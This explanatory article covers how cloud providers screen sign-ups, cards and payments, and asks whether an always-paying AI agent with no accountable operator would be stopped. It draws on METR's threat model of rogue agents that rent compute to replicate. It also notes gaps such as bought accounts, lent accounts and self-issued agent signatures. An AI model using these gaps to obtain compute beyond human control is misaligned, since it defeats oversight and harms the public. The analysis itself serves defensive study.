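# How cloud providers screen new accounts, payments and spending, and whether a paying AI agent would be stopped

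## What cloud providers stand to lose on a new account

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A provider owns data centers full of servers, and a customer can rent anything from a slice of one processor to several hundred GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) for as long as the work lasts. NIST, the American standards institute, lists "on-demand self-service" as an essential characteristic of the cloud in its 2011 definition, meaning that customers take up and release resources with almost no contact with the provider. Public clouds sell this way to almost anyone, so they open most of their accounts for strangers, whom they screen mainly to avoid losing money.

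DigitalOcean, a mid-sized American provider, has customers in about 190 countries and can take a user from inquiry to a running machine within minutes, according to its annual report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2026). In late 2025, about 155,600 of those customers were spending between $50 and $500 a month. No provider can afford to have an employee vet a $60-a-month customer, so most screening has to be automatic and cheap.

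### Use first, bill later

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compares its pricing to that of water and electricity because customers pay for what they use and incur no further charges once they stop. Its billing is postpaid, meaning that it charges for cloud use afterwards and lends the customer the cost in the meantime. AWS issues an invoice at the end of the month and by default charges the card on file, which it says typically happens between the first and the fifth of the next month.

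Other billing arrangements extend more or less credit. Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle* describes four arrangements, and customers who sign up online cannot choose between the monthly and the threshold cycle.

| Arrangement | When the customer pays | What the provider has lent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Invoiced | On agreed terms after a monthly invoice, for example within 30 days | A month of use, plus whatever accrues while the invoice is outstanding |
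| Monthly | Automatically, on the second day of the next month | Up to a month of use |
| Threshold | Automatically, when the balance reaches a set amount, and on the first of each month | The threshold, plus whatever accrues before the charge goes through |
| Prepaid | Before use, with a minimum purchase of $10 | Nothing in principle; a little if the meter lags |

Google's prepaid arrangement covers only one product, access to its Gemini models through a service for developers. Even prepaid customers can end up owing Google money, because processing delays can push their balance below zero. Google then pauses the service and deducts the shortfall from the customer's next purchase. If the customer never makes another purchase, Google isn't paid for that computing.

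### Four kinds of loss

The most obvious loss is an unpaid bill. A bill can go unpaid because the card has expired, the issuer declines the charge, or the customer has no money or never meant to pay. Google Cloud's *Split charging cycles for online billing accounts* lists overdue balances, declined payments and invalid payment methods as problems with postpaid accounts. Companies set money aside for these losses as expected credit losses. DigitalOcean includes that provision in general and administrative expenses, which came to $138.5 million in 2025, or 15% of revenue. Those expenses also include salaries, rent, insurance and payment processing fees, so the total is only a very loose upper limit on the company's bad debt costs.

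A chargeback is the forced return of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. The merchant loses money it had already received and usually owes a fee as well. The typical cause is a stolen card number, though cardholders also dispute charges they made themselves.

Providers can also lose the free credit they give new customers as advertising. Google's credit covers all use during the free trial, and DigitalOcean's promotional credits typically expire within two months. Providers expect to lose money on the credit and earn it back from the customers who stay. Someone who opens twenty accounts to collect twenty credits gets the computing but never becomes a paying customer. Because no bill goes unpaid, the loss would not appear in accounts receivable.

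The last kind of loss comes from customers who harm others by sending spam, attacking other networks or hosting illegal material, even if they pay every bill on time. DigitalOcean reports that it sometimes faces legal claims and regulatory actions over what its customers do. It relies mainly on two American laws to protect it from liability, one for copyright and one for content that users post, but warns investors that neither protection is secure. Bills in Congress would narrow the protection for user content, and recent litigation has made it unclear how far the copyright law protects companies that host a lot of user content. DigitalOcean also says that it does not typically monitor its customers' content or activities, so harm may occur before it can act.

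### Exposure

Exposure is the most a provider can lose on an account before it is paid or stops service. It is the spending rate multiplied by the unpaid time:

exposure = dollars per hour × hours unpaid

Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour. If an account runs one for a 30-day month (720 hours) without paying, the provider could lose $1,440. With a hundred GPUs, it could lose $144,000. Charging the card on the fifth of the next month instead of the first gives the account four more days, which adds $19,200 for the hundred GPUs.

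A provider can lower the rate of spending by limiting how many machines a new account may run, or shorten the time before payment through threshold billing, which charges the customer once the balance reaches a set amount. Google Cloud gives $100 as an example of a first threshold. A single GPU at $2 an hour takes 50 hours to reach it, so the exposure falls from $1,440 to about $100. A hundred GPUs reach it in half an hour. Google warns that the amount charged can exceed the threshold when costs build up very quickly, because its systems take time to register them, but it does not say how long that delay is for charges. Each hour of delay would add $200 in this example, and a full day would bring the debt to about $4,900, still far less than the $144,000 exposure without threshold billing.

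Google also raises the threshold automatically when an account in good standing reaches it and pays, perhaps several times, up to a final amount. In effect, the customer has a credit line that grows with repayment. This protects the provider well against people who default on the first bill, but less well against a customer who pays for months and then stops, because by then the credit line is large.

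The formula uses list prices, so it may overstate the provider's loss. An unpaid GPU hour costs the provider the full $2 if a paying customer was waiting for the GPU, but little more than the electricity if the GPU would otherwise have stood idle. The formula also leaves out harm to third parties. A server that rents for $5 a month can send a great deal of spam, and the resulting cost to the provider is unrelated to the size of the bill.

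### What happens in a card payment

A card payment involves five parties. The customer uses a card to pay the merchant, which here is the cloud provider. A processor handles card payments for the merchant, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the banks. The issuer, the bank or company that issued the card, approves or declines each charge.

When the customer enters a card number, the provider passes it to the processor, which sends a request over the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid and that the account has enough money or credit, and replies within seconds. Its approval, called authorization, shows that the card works but not that the cardholder agreed to the charge, so someone using another person's card number can obtain it. The provider then claims the approved amount, a step called capture, and the money moves, less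 fees, to the provider's bank.

Weeks later, the cardholder may find a charge they do not recognize on their statement and dispute it with the issuer, which pulls the money back along the same chain. The provider can contest the chargeback with evidence, but it cannot take back the month of computing already used.

On a postpaid account, the provider authorizes the card at sign-up, the customer uses the service, the provider captures the payment, and any dispute comes after that. Suppose the $2-an-hour GPU runs for two months on a stolen card. The first month's charge of $1,440 goes through, and the customer owes another $1,440 for the second month. If the real cardholder then disputes the first charge and blocks the card, the provider is short $2,880 plus the fee. A cleared payment can be reversed for as long as the cardholder can dispute it, so the unpaid time in the formula can extend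 back to the day the account opened.

### The controls, in order

A new customer reaches the provider's controls in roughly this order, though providers differ and some of the checks recur later:

1. Sign-up screening. The provider gives the registration a risk score, an estimate of how likely a sign-up or payment is to be fraudulent, and uses it to accept, question or refuse. It may add a velocity limit, a cap on how many sign-ups, payments or dollars of use it allows in a given time.
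2. Card checks. The provider asks the issuer for an authorization and scores the payment as well.
3. Rules on payment instruments. The provider decides which kinds of card, bank payment or other means it will accept at all.
4. Identity checks. Know your customer (KYC) means establishing and recording who a customer is, as banks must and some cloud providers do. Step-up verification is an extra check, such as a document request, that the provider applies only to accounts that look risky.
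5. Limits on free trials and GPUs. A quota is the most of a resource that an account may use at once; in *New startups can’t acquire cloud resources*, an undated complaint from someone who launches startups, new accounts at AWS and Google begin with a GPU quota of zero.
6. Spending limits and billing alerts. These cap the bill or warn of a billing anomaly, which is spending that departs from what an account's own history predicts.

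Every control produces false positives, meaning legitimate customers whom it flags or refuses. Refusals are expensive in a business where providers know little about their customers and the customers are small. At DigitalOcean's 2025 gross margin of 60%, a customer who spends $100 a month brings in $720 of gross profit over a year. Turning away two such customers by mistake costs about as much as letting one GPU run unpaid for a month. Providers notice the unpaid GPU but never hear from most of the people they turned away, so they may underestimate what false positives cost them.

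### A customer who always pays

Most of these controls screen for customers who will not pay or whose payments will be reversed. The reliably paying agent is a deliberately extreme test of how they would handle a customer with neither problem. It is an AI agent with no identifiable, accountable human operator, whose payments all clear and whose charges nobody ever disputes. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

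From the outside, the reliably paying agent, which has nobody answerable for it, looks similar to two more ordinary arrangements. In the first, a company lets an agent rent servers on the company's account. The company owes the bill and answers for what the servers do, and the provider can contact it. In the second, a person willingly lends an account to an agent that works for nobody. The account has the person's real name and card, so they would honestly pass an identity check. They remain answerable under the provider's terms, even if they have no idea what is running.

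A customer can give a false identity and still pay, or give a true one and not pay. A man who registers under an invented company name may pay with his own money, while a student with a genuine passport may run up a bill and default. Among human customers, false identities and bad payments tend to go together because a thief with a stolen card usually has to give a false name, so a fraud system can reasonably treat signs of a false identity as a warning about the payment. That inference fails for an AI agent that always pays. After a year of cleared bills, the provider has good evidence that the next one will clear but almost no evidence about who is paying.

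The agent therefore leaves no unpaid bills and causes no chargebacks. It might use up a free credit, though it can afford to do without one. Of the four kinds of loss, only harm to others gives the provider much financial reason to care who this customer is, and the provider may learn of that harm only after it has happened.

The question comes from research on AI systems that escape human control. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, considers agents that nobody controls, which earn money and spend it on computing to run more copies of themselves. Such agents have no legal standing, so they cannot sign a contract or hold an account in their own right. METR thinks this would make it harder for them to buy or rent GPUs, but probably wouldn't prevent it. Its authors disagree about how far such agents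 would scale.

Their disagreement matters a good deal for how dangerous the scenario is, but less for account screening. A provider decides on one sign-up at a time, and even an agent population that never held a noticeable share of the world's GPUs would need a first account. Renting also has an advantage over buying, because the cloud provider takes delivery of the GPUs, installs them and keeps them running, all of which a buyer would need someone to do.

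METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents working inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Such an agent could run on machines its developer already pays for, without opening a cloud account. Account screening affects only agents that have to get their computing from someone else.

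## Screening an account at sign-up

When a stranger signs up, the provider has only what they typed and what their browser and internet connection reveal. It has to guess from this, usually within seconds, whether they will pay. It looks for links to accounts it already knows and works out a risk score. Then it accepts the customer, asks for more evidence, passes the case to an employee or refuses the application.

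AWS has published a sample design for companies that want to protect free trials from fraud. A new user enters an email address, a phone number and a card number. The system checks the card with the payment processor, compares the email address and phone number with hourly updated lists of disposable ones, and passes everything to a machine-learning model, which returns a fraud score. If the score is acceptable, the user gets an email with a confirmation link. AWS does not say whether it screens its own cloud customers this way. Google Cloud and Hetzner, a German hosting company, publish some rules for applicants. But most of the detail about screening methods comes from companies that sell fraud detection and have an interest in making it sound effective.

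### The signals

Stripe, which processes card payments and sells a fraud detection service called Radar, is one of these companies. Stripe's *Fake account creation* covers most of the signals in this table. The last column gives plausible examples, because Stripe publishes no error rates for individual signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Honest customers it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Whether the address is disposable or looks machine-generated, and how old its domain is | People who use aliases for privacy; a company that registered its domain last week |
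| Phone number | Whether the customer can receive a code, and whether the number comes from a mobile carrier or an internet phone service | Small firms with internet phone systems |
| Device fingerprint | Whether the same mix of browser settings, screen size, fonts and graphics has appeared before | Students in a computer lab; employees with identical laptops |
| IP address type | Whether the connection comes from a home network or from a data center or VPN | Remote workers; developers who work on rented servers |
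| Mismatched details | Whether name, address, language, currency and location fit together | Travelers, emigrants and people who have just moved |
| Sign-up speed | Whether the form took less time than a person needs, and how many sign-ups arrive from one source | People whose browser fills in forms for them; a class that signs up together |
| Unpaid balances | Whether the customer owes money on another account | Someone who is disputing an invoice |

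Every customer has to give an email address, so it is easy to check. *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* (Lee) describes two email tests from Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects website traffic and also rents out computing. One detects disposable addresses. The other rates addresses as low, medium or high risk, so a first and last name at a well-known domain is rated less risky than random characters at a new one. Stripe also advises closer scrutiny of very new domains, reasoning that legitimate users rarely sign up with a domain registered days earlier. That assumption is more doubtful in cloud computing, since someone starting a company may well register its domain and rent its first server on the same day.

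In its *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024, last changed in July 2026), Hetzner asks customers to avoid free email addresses if possible. It presumably words this as a request because many people have only free addresses. A paid address gives Hetzner slightly more evidence about a customer, because another company has probably billed the owner.

Hetzner and Google Cloud both ask customers to turn off any VPN (virtual private network), a service that routes traffic through another computer, hiding the customer's own IP address. Hetzner says VPNs make it harder to verify identity and assess fraud risk. Google Cloud also analyzes browser signals, and suggests that customers who have trouble try a private browsing window or turn off extensions such as ad blockers. People who rent servers are probably more likely than most to use a company VPN, work on a remote machine or block tracking in their browser.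 These signals may therefore produce more false positives for a cloud provider than for an online shop.

Google Cloud also asks customers to enter their name, billing address and contact details exactly as they appear in the card issuer's records. It says mismatched payment information is a common cause of failed sign-ups. Some of those mismatches must come from typing errors and old addresses.

Unpaid balances are the most direct evidence of whether a customer pays. Google Cloud requires anyone who owes money on an existing Google account to pay it before opening a new billing account, and Hetzner gives unpaid invoices as a reason for rejecting orders. Both rules are easy to apply when a debtor returns under the same name, but if the debtor uses a new name, the provider has to find the link to the earlier debt itself.

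### Linking a sign-up to earlier accounts

The usual method is link analysis, which Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* describes. The provider treats every email address, phone number, device fingerprint and billing address as a point on a graph and connects accounts that share one. Suppose it closed account A for nonpayment. Someone then opens account B with a new name and email address but the same device fingerprint as A, and account C with a third name but the same phone number as B. The graph puts all three accounts in one cluster, even though A and C share no details.

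Some links are stronger than others. Two customers with the same IP address may be strangers at the same university, while two with the same phone number and billing address are probably one person or one household. Stripe recommends a score based on the number and strength of the links, so that one weak link leads to an extra check and four strong ones to a refusal. It also recommends searching the graph again whenever investigators confirm that an account is abusive, since this may expose others that looked clean at sign-up. Velocity limits can use the same data. In Stripe's example, after three sign-ups from one device or IP address in 24 hours, the provider looks more closely at the next one or delays it.

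Linking works best against one person with many accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid about $252, or 11 cents each, for 2,290 YouTube accounts through a website for small paid tasks. Real people created the accounts, so methods that look for a common creator could not be expected to work.

Cloud accounts are harder to make because they usually require a card, but people sell these accounts too. *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), by the security company DomainTools, surveyed websites that advertise ready-made accounts for email, payment and cloud services, including some that have supposedly already passed identity checks. Older accounts cost more because they avoid the filters that companies apply to new ones. The survey covered advertisements, and some of the sellers may well be cheating their buyers.

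Sign-up screening can't stop someone who buys such an account, because the buyer never signs up. The provider has to notice that the account has a new owner. DomainTools suggests looking for accounts that do nothing for months and then become very active, and for logins from a new region and an unfamiliar device followed immediately by a change of recovery email. A customer who replaces a laptop while abroad could look much the same, so a further login check makes more sense than closing the account.

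Social networks also struggle with fake accounts that get past registration. According to *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023), Facebook disabled the vast majority of fakes during sign-up, but similar tests could not catch the rest until their features had changed substantially. The fakes that survived and formed connections still made up roughly 5% of monthly active users in 2019, according to *Friend or Faux* (2020). A cloud provider is somewhat better placed because a new customer soon starts using servers and owing money, which gives the provider new evidence.

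### Telling people from software

Fraudsters who want many accounts usually automate the work, so providers test whether a person is filling in the form. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. AWS sells a tool for sign-up pages that combines CAPTCHAs with silent challenges, which the visitor's browser answers in the background. Other tests check for automated behavior. Stripe's examples are forms completed in a fraction of a second, typing without pauses or corrections, and a cursor that moves in straight lines or not at all.

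All of these treat automation as a warning sign, which was reasonable when few honest customers had reason to automate a sign-up. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half the traffic to the sites it serves is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part. That figure includes crawlers that never open an account, so the share of sign-ups made by agents could be far lower.

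Some providers now want agents to sign up. In April 2026 Cloudflare announced a system, designed with Stripe, that lets agents open accounts, start paid subscriptions and register domains. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) reports that no human has to visit a dashboard or enter card details. An unofficial summary, sysdesign-wiki's *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (2026), adds that Stripe attests to the user's identity and passes on a payment token. If so, Cloudflare relies on Stripe to identify the person behind the agent.

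Cloudflare no longer requires a sign-up for short jobs. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) explains that an agent can put a program online under a temporary account, which Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes unless someone claims it. The time limit reduces Cloudflare's exposure, so it does not need to know who the customer is.

Control of a single visit can also pass from a person to an agent and back, for example when a shopper leaves the checkout to an assistant. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, argue that one-time tests such as CAPTCHAs miss this. Cloudflare's Precursor instead scores cursor movements and other behavior throughout the visit. It made 206 million evaluations in one 24-hour period, and Lee and Elmore report that suspicious behavior often appeared partway through a visit. They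 do not report how often Precursor was wrong. Precursor would also have little behavior to score on a sign-up page, where most people spend only a minute or two.

In April 2026, Google similarly expanded reCAPTCHA, its own test for telling humans from bots, into a broader service called Fraud Defense. The service also tries to detect AI agents and includes a QR-code challenge, according to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*.

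Another approach is to let honest agents identify themselves. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a protocol for this, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their text is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The protocol works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address.
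2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can treat the address as the agent's identifier and recognize it next time.

The website then decides what to do with the request. *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, by Cloudflare's competitor Akamai, describes a version already in use. Akamai checks the signature, and its clients choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

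Meunier and Major say explicitly that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request, and that nothing stops an operator from abandoning one web address and starting again at another. An agent with no accountable operator could produce a valid signature if it controlled a web address.

Signatures also leave the provider unable to distinguish between people who use the same agent. If thousands of customers sign up through one agent service, they may all arrive with the same device fingerprint and data-center IP address, which makes those signals nearly useless for linking. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind a proof-of-human credential called World ID, proposed a remedy in November 2026. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* sets out its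 four levels of identification, from which a website would choose according to risk:

| Level | What the website can recognize |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent |
| Session | One session, separately from the agent's other users |
| Account | The same user across sessions, through a stable identifier |
| Unique | The same user everywhere, through a third party's identifier such as a government ID |

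A website would report abusive users to the agent's operator, who would have to act against them. The account level would give a cloud provider back much of the linking it loses with shared agents. But the plan is at an early stage and has no timetable. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that the members of the coalition behind it are unnamed. Both companies also offer products that would fit into the framework, so they are not neutral about whether one is needed.

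### From signals to a score

A provider can't conclude much from any single signal. Suppose 1% of sign-ups are fraudulent, and 40% of fraudulent sign-ups come through a VPN, compared with 8% of honest ones. A VPN then raises the odds of fraud fivefold, from 1:99 to 5:99, which is about a 5% chance. If the provider refused every sign-up that came through a VPN, about 19 of every 20 it refused would be honest.

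Suppose the customer also has a disposable email address, which is 20 times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. The odds of fraud rise to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. Multiplying the odds by 20 assumes that the two signals are independent, and they may well not be. If honest people who care about privacy tend to use both a VPN and a disposable address, the pair is weaker evidence of fraud than the 50% suggests, unless fraudsters combine them just as readily.

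A machine-learning model can learn such combinations from past sign-ups if the outcomes of those sign-ups are known. Google Cloud's Fraud Defense supplies reason codes for risky events along with its scores. The codes are most useful when a person reviews the case, because a reviewer has nothing to check with only a score of 0.8.

### Accept, challenge, review or refuse

After scoring an account, a provider must decide how to treat it. Stripe suggests admitting low-risk customers immediately and giving moderate-risk customers a quick test, such as confirming a phone number that a carrier lookup shows is real. For high-risk customers, it advises withholding whatever makes the account worth abusing, such as a trial or a referral payment, until they have shown some ordinary behavior. An honest customer wrongly scored as high-risk then waits a few days instead of losing the account. A cloud provider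 might open the account without free credit or GPUs.

Besides screening the person, Hetzner checks whether the number and value of the products in a first order seem plausible. It may reject large or expensive orders or decline to process them automatically. It suggests that new customers start with a cheaper machine. Customers who need something unusual can describe their setup and planned use when they order, which lets Hetzner check the order by hand more quickly. Hetzner may also ask for an identity document or a prepayment by credit card.

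This makes sense because a larger order exposes the provider to more risk. It is hard on researchers and startups that need a lot of computing from the first day, though they do have a project to describe.

Hetzner gives an email address for people who have trouble registering or think it has rejected an order by mistake. Google Cloud advises people whose sign-up fails to work through its troubleshooting steps and try again. Appeals take staff time, but they are one of the few ways a provider can find out about legitimate customers it has rejected.

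Explaining a refusal helps honest customers fix the problem, but it also helps fraudsters. Lee and Elmore call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". If a site always responds to suspected bots in the same way, the bots' developers can probe it and work out how its defenses operate. They propose randomly varying the response among blocking, challenging and allowing. That may be tolerable for a web page that a visitor can reload, but an honest customer refused at random during sign-up may go elsewhere. Hetzner's approach of publishing general advice and handling individual cases by email seems a better compromise for a cloud provider.

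### How many flags are right

Suppose a provider gets 100,000 sign-ups in a month, and 1% of them, or 1,000, are fraudulent. If its score flags 90% of the fraudulent sign-ups and 2% of the honest ones, it produces 900 correct flags and 1,980 false alarms (2% of 99,000), so only about 31% of the flags are correct.

The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because honest customers outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1. With the same score, 83% of flags would be correct if 10% of sign-ups were fraudulent, but only 4% would be correct if 0.1% were. Low figures occur in practice. *An Application of Random Walk on Fake Account Detection Problem* (2019), a paper on social networks, cites a case in which only about 5% of reviewed accounts were fake.

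Whether to refuse everyone who is flagged depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose each fraudulent customer costs the provider $1,440, as in the earlier GPU example, and each honest one brings in $720 of gross profit a year. Refusing all 2,880 flagged customers avoids about $1.30 million in losses but gives up about $1.43 million in profit, so the provider would do better to ignore the score altogether. Refusing a customer pays only when

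chance of fraud > profit from an honest customer / (that profit + loss from a fraudulent one)

With these figures, the break-even point is 720 / 2,160, or a one in three chance of fraud. This threshold depends heavily on the provider's other controls. If threshold billing limits the loss to $100, refusing an account saves money only when the chance of fraud is above 88%. A provider with tight limits on new accounts can therefore accept much riskier customers.

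The provider can also flag fewer people. Suppose that with a higher cutoff the score catches 70% of fraud and flags 0.5% of honest customers:

| | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sign-ups flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Fraudulent sign-ups missed | 100 | 300 |
| Honest customers flagged | 1,980 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 59% |
| Gain from refusing everyone flagged | –$130,000 | +$652,000 |

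The higher cutoff misses three times as much fraud and still leaves the provider far better off.

Human review of the 2,880 sign-ups flagged at the lower cutoff takes 480 hours at ten minutes each, or about three full-time employees. If the reviewers judge 90% of cases correctly, they stop 810 fraudulent sign-ups and turn away 198 honest customers. At $40 an hour, the review costs $19,200, and the provider's net gain is about $1 million.

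The 90% is optimistic. Reviewers who see only the signals that went into the score may not do much better than the score did. They need new information, such as a document or the customer's account of what the servers are for. A provider with one reviewer can also handle only about 960 cases a month, fewer than even the higher cutoff produces. It would have to raise the cutoff further or clear the easy cases first with a quick automatic challenge, because honest customers won't wait long when a competitor can give them a server in minutes.

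### Measuring whether screening works

To judge the control, a provider would want to know what share of fraud it catches, what share of honest customers it flags and what share of its flags are correct. The provider would also track how long reviews take, how many people give up at a challenge and how many refusals staff reverse on appeal.

A refused customer never gets the chance to pay or default, so a provider that refuses everyone it flags can't tell the 900 fraudulent customers from the 1,980 legitimate ones. Appeals reveal only some of the wrongly refused customers. A better way is to admit a small random sample of flagged customers under tight limits and see who pays. Admitting 5% of the 2,880 would let in 144 customers, about 45 of them fraudulent. If exposure is held to $100 each, the experiment costs at most about $4,500 in unpaid use and gives the share of correct flags to within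 about eight percentage points.

The 100 fraudulent customers the score missed are among the 97,120 accounts it passed. The provider finds them when a bill goes unpaid or a cardholder disputes a charge, which can take weeks or months, so the data it uses to judge the score is always somewhat old.

Those same events usually define fraud for the model. Stripe, for instance, trains Radar on dispute data along with customer and browsing information. A model trained on disputes and unpaid bills becomes good at predicting them. If someone signs up under an invented name and then pays every month, the provider records the decision to accept them as correct, and the next version of the model will be slightly more likely to accept similar customers.

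## Checking the card and scoring the payment

A postpaid provider may not collect its first payment until a month after the customer starts using servers, so it checks at sign-up whether the card works and whether the person entering the number is allowed to use it. Testing the card is easy, but finding out who is using it is much harder, and most card checks give only indirect evidence of this.

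### What each card check proves

The simplest check uses only the card number. Its last digit is a check digit, calculated from the others with a formula called the Luhn algorithm. To check the number, software doubles every second digit, starting with the one next to the check digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. This catches any single mistyped digit. But the formula is public and one random number in ten satisfies it, so a pass doesn't show that a bank issued the card. The sample design from AWS runs this check first and contacts the payment processor only if the number passes.

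The processor then asks the issuer to check the security code, the three or four digits printed on the card. Card-industry rules forbid merchants to keep this code after a payment, so a thief who copies a shop's customer database shouldn't find it there, but can still get it by tricking the cardholder into entering it at a fake shop. A match shows that the customer has seen the card or has a complete copy of its details.

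The issuer can also compare the billing address with its own records. The postal code is usually the only informative part, McKenzie says in *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*, a podcast interview with Emily Sands, who runs Stripe's data and machine-learning group. McKenzie used to work at Stripe and still advises it. He adds that a charge can go through with a wrong postal code if the processor and the issuer allow it. The merchant therefore often has to decide what a mismatch means. AWS lists a name or address that differs from the bank's records among the most common reasons for declined payments.

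The provider next places a small test authorization on the card, typically for $1, according to an answer in the AWS support forum thread *Account verification stuck beyond stated window*. Approval shows that the account is open and that the issuer will approve a charge from this merchant today. It is weak evidence that the issuer will approve $1,440 next month, since a card with $5 left on it would also pass.

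The customer who started the thread had waited more than four days for a verification that AWS said could take up to two, and couldn't use its services while waiting. Their bank had told them that the card could make international online payments. According to the answer, the $1 authorization had probably failed, and such cases need manual review. One complaint can't show how often false positives happen, but it does show that a customer affected by one may not know which check failed or whether the bank or the provider is responsible.

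The strongest card check is 3-D Secure, in which the bank that issued the card authenticates the cardholder. The provider redirects the customer to the bank, which might text a code, or ask for a fingerprint or approval in its app. The bank then tells the provider whether the customer passed. AWS's *Managing your payment verifications* explains that banks may ask for this when someone registers an account, adds or updates a card, or pays online. Rules in Europe and the UK require such authentication for many online payments, with exemptions. McKenzie gives the example of a magazine subscriber who authenticates at sign-up and shouldn't have to do it again in month six.

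A pass shows that someone with access to the cardholder's phone or bank login approved the charge. Under the card networks' rules, it also generally moves the cost of a later fraud dispute from the merchant to the issuer. A pass doesn't show who will use the servers, and a person who willingly lends an account to an AI agent can answer all of these checks truthfully.

A payment that fails a check need not be refused, because honest people mistype security codes. Stripe used to let merchants block every payment with a wrong code. It now lets them combine the mismatch with a risk score, so payments that otherwise look safe can go through. Sands told McKenzie that this change raised payment success rates by 1.3 percentage points without increasing fraud. The figure comes from Stripe and describes its own product, though an increase is plausible.

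### How stolen cards show themselves

A thief with complete card details can pass every check above except, usually, 3-D Secure. So providers also look at how customers use their cards.

Someone with a list of stolen card numbers may try several before one works, so a single account or IP address may be linked to many cards. Stripe's *How we built it* lists the number of cards previously seen at an IP address among the signals in Radar, the company's fraud detection service, and notes that a high number can have an innocent explanation. For example, people in the same office may each pay with their own card.

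In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who work with the payments company Ant International, wanted a model to notice this kind of behavior, such as switching cards after a decline or retrying within minutes. In the first stage of training, the model saw the older part of a customer's payment history and had to pick the summary of what that customer did next from a set that included other customers' summaries. When the other customers were chosen at random, the model could often succeed just by matching how much and how often people spent, and the finished fraud detector caught 5.6% of fraud when it could intervene on only 0.5% of payments. When they were similarly active customers, the model had to learn finer habits, and the detector caught 24.6% at the same limit.

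These figures come from a digital wallet whose customers had made about 126 earlier payments on average, whereas a new cloud customer has made none with the provider. Ant's service for small merchants is a closer comparison, because 77% of its test payments came without any history. The best version caught only 14% of fraud on that service under the same limit.

The reverse pattern is one card on many accounts. It may mean that a thief is spreading out the spending or that somebody is collecting free credits, but it may also be a consultant who opens a separate account for each client. A provider can count the accounts that use the card on its own service, but only a processor can see the card at other merchants. Stripe says there is a 92% chance that it has seen a given card before.

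Bursts of tiny charges suggest card testing, in which criminals find out which card numbers work before they use or sell them. They run through a list of stolen numbers or guess new ones. The charges Sands describes range from one cent to a dollar. Charities suffer a lot from card testing because donors choose the amount. Even a criminal with no interest in servers could test cards on a cloud sign-up page that places a $1 authorization.

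McKenzie ran a small software business that card testers attacked. They used invented Hotmail addresses that all ended in six digits, a pattern he had never seen among roughly 8,000 real customers. When an order looked suspicious enough, he gave the software away and displayed the usual message for a successful payment. The testers' results became useless because bad cards now appeared to work, and they soon left. Software costs nothing to copy, but a cloud provider that did this would be giving away computing.

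Card testers often hide among the payments of large merchants, where a spike might be a flash sale. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* quotes the analyst David Mattei, who thinks companies that see traffic across many merchants and banks are best placed to detect card testing. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* repeats Stripe's claim that a new model raised detection of these attacks on its largest users from 59% to 97%. That figure can only count attacks that Stripe eventually identified.

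Merchants also tend to distrust a card from one country when the buyer is in another. McKenzie, who lives partly in Japan and partly in the United States, says that rules against such payments have often caused him trouble as a customer. Radar can show a merchant how many fraudulent and how many legitimate past payments a proposed rule would have stopped. A cloud provider with customers in 190 countries should check those numbers before it adopts a country rule.

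The last sign is a dispute. If the provider contests it, a fairly junior employee of the issuer decides the case. By McKenzie's account, that employee handles at least a hundred cases in an eight-hour day, or less than five minutes each. The provider probably pays the dispute fee even if it wins.

### How a payment score works

A payment score combines these signals into one number. Stripe has published a fair amount about how Radar does it.

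Engineers first define features, which are facts about a payment that software can calculate. Radar uses more than 1,000 and returns its answer in under 100 milliseconds. Some features are obvious, such as whether the cardholder's name fits the email address. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a summary of Stripe's published material, also mentions the number of countries where a card has worked. Many features are counts, such as how often a card has appeared in the past 12 hours. These counts are hard to compute because a thief may submit several payments within a tenth of a second, and an out-of-date count would miss them.

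The model then needs labels, which record whether past payments were fraudulent. Stripe gets them automatically when cardholders dispute charges. Merchants can add more by refunding a payment and marking it as fraudulent. The model learns from these examples which combinations of features tend to precede fraud. Fraudsters change their methods, so Stripe retrains the model regularly. ByteByteGo reports that newer data alone can raise the share of fraud caught by up to half a percentage point a month.

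For each new payment the model produces a score. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives the default thresholds:

| Score (0–99) | Risk level | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65 | Normal | Accept |
| 65 to 74 | Elevated | Accept; the merchant may be able to review it |
| 75 and above | High | Block |

Stripe doesn't treat a score of 75 as a 75% chance of fraud. To learn what the score means for its own customers, a provider would have to check what share of its past payments with similar scores ended in a dispute.

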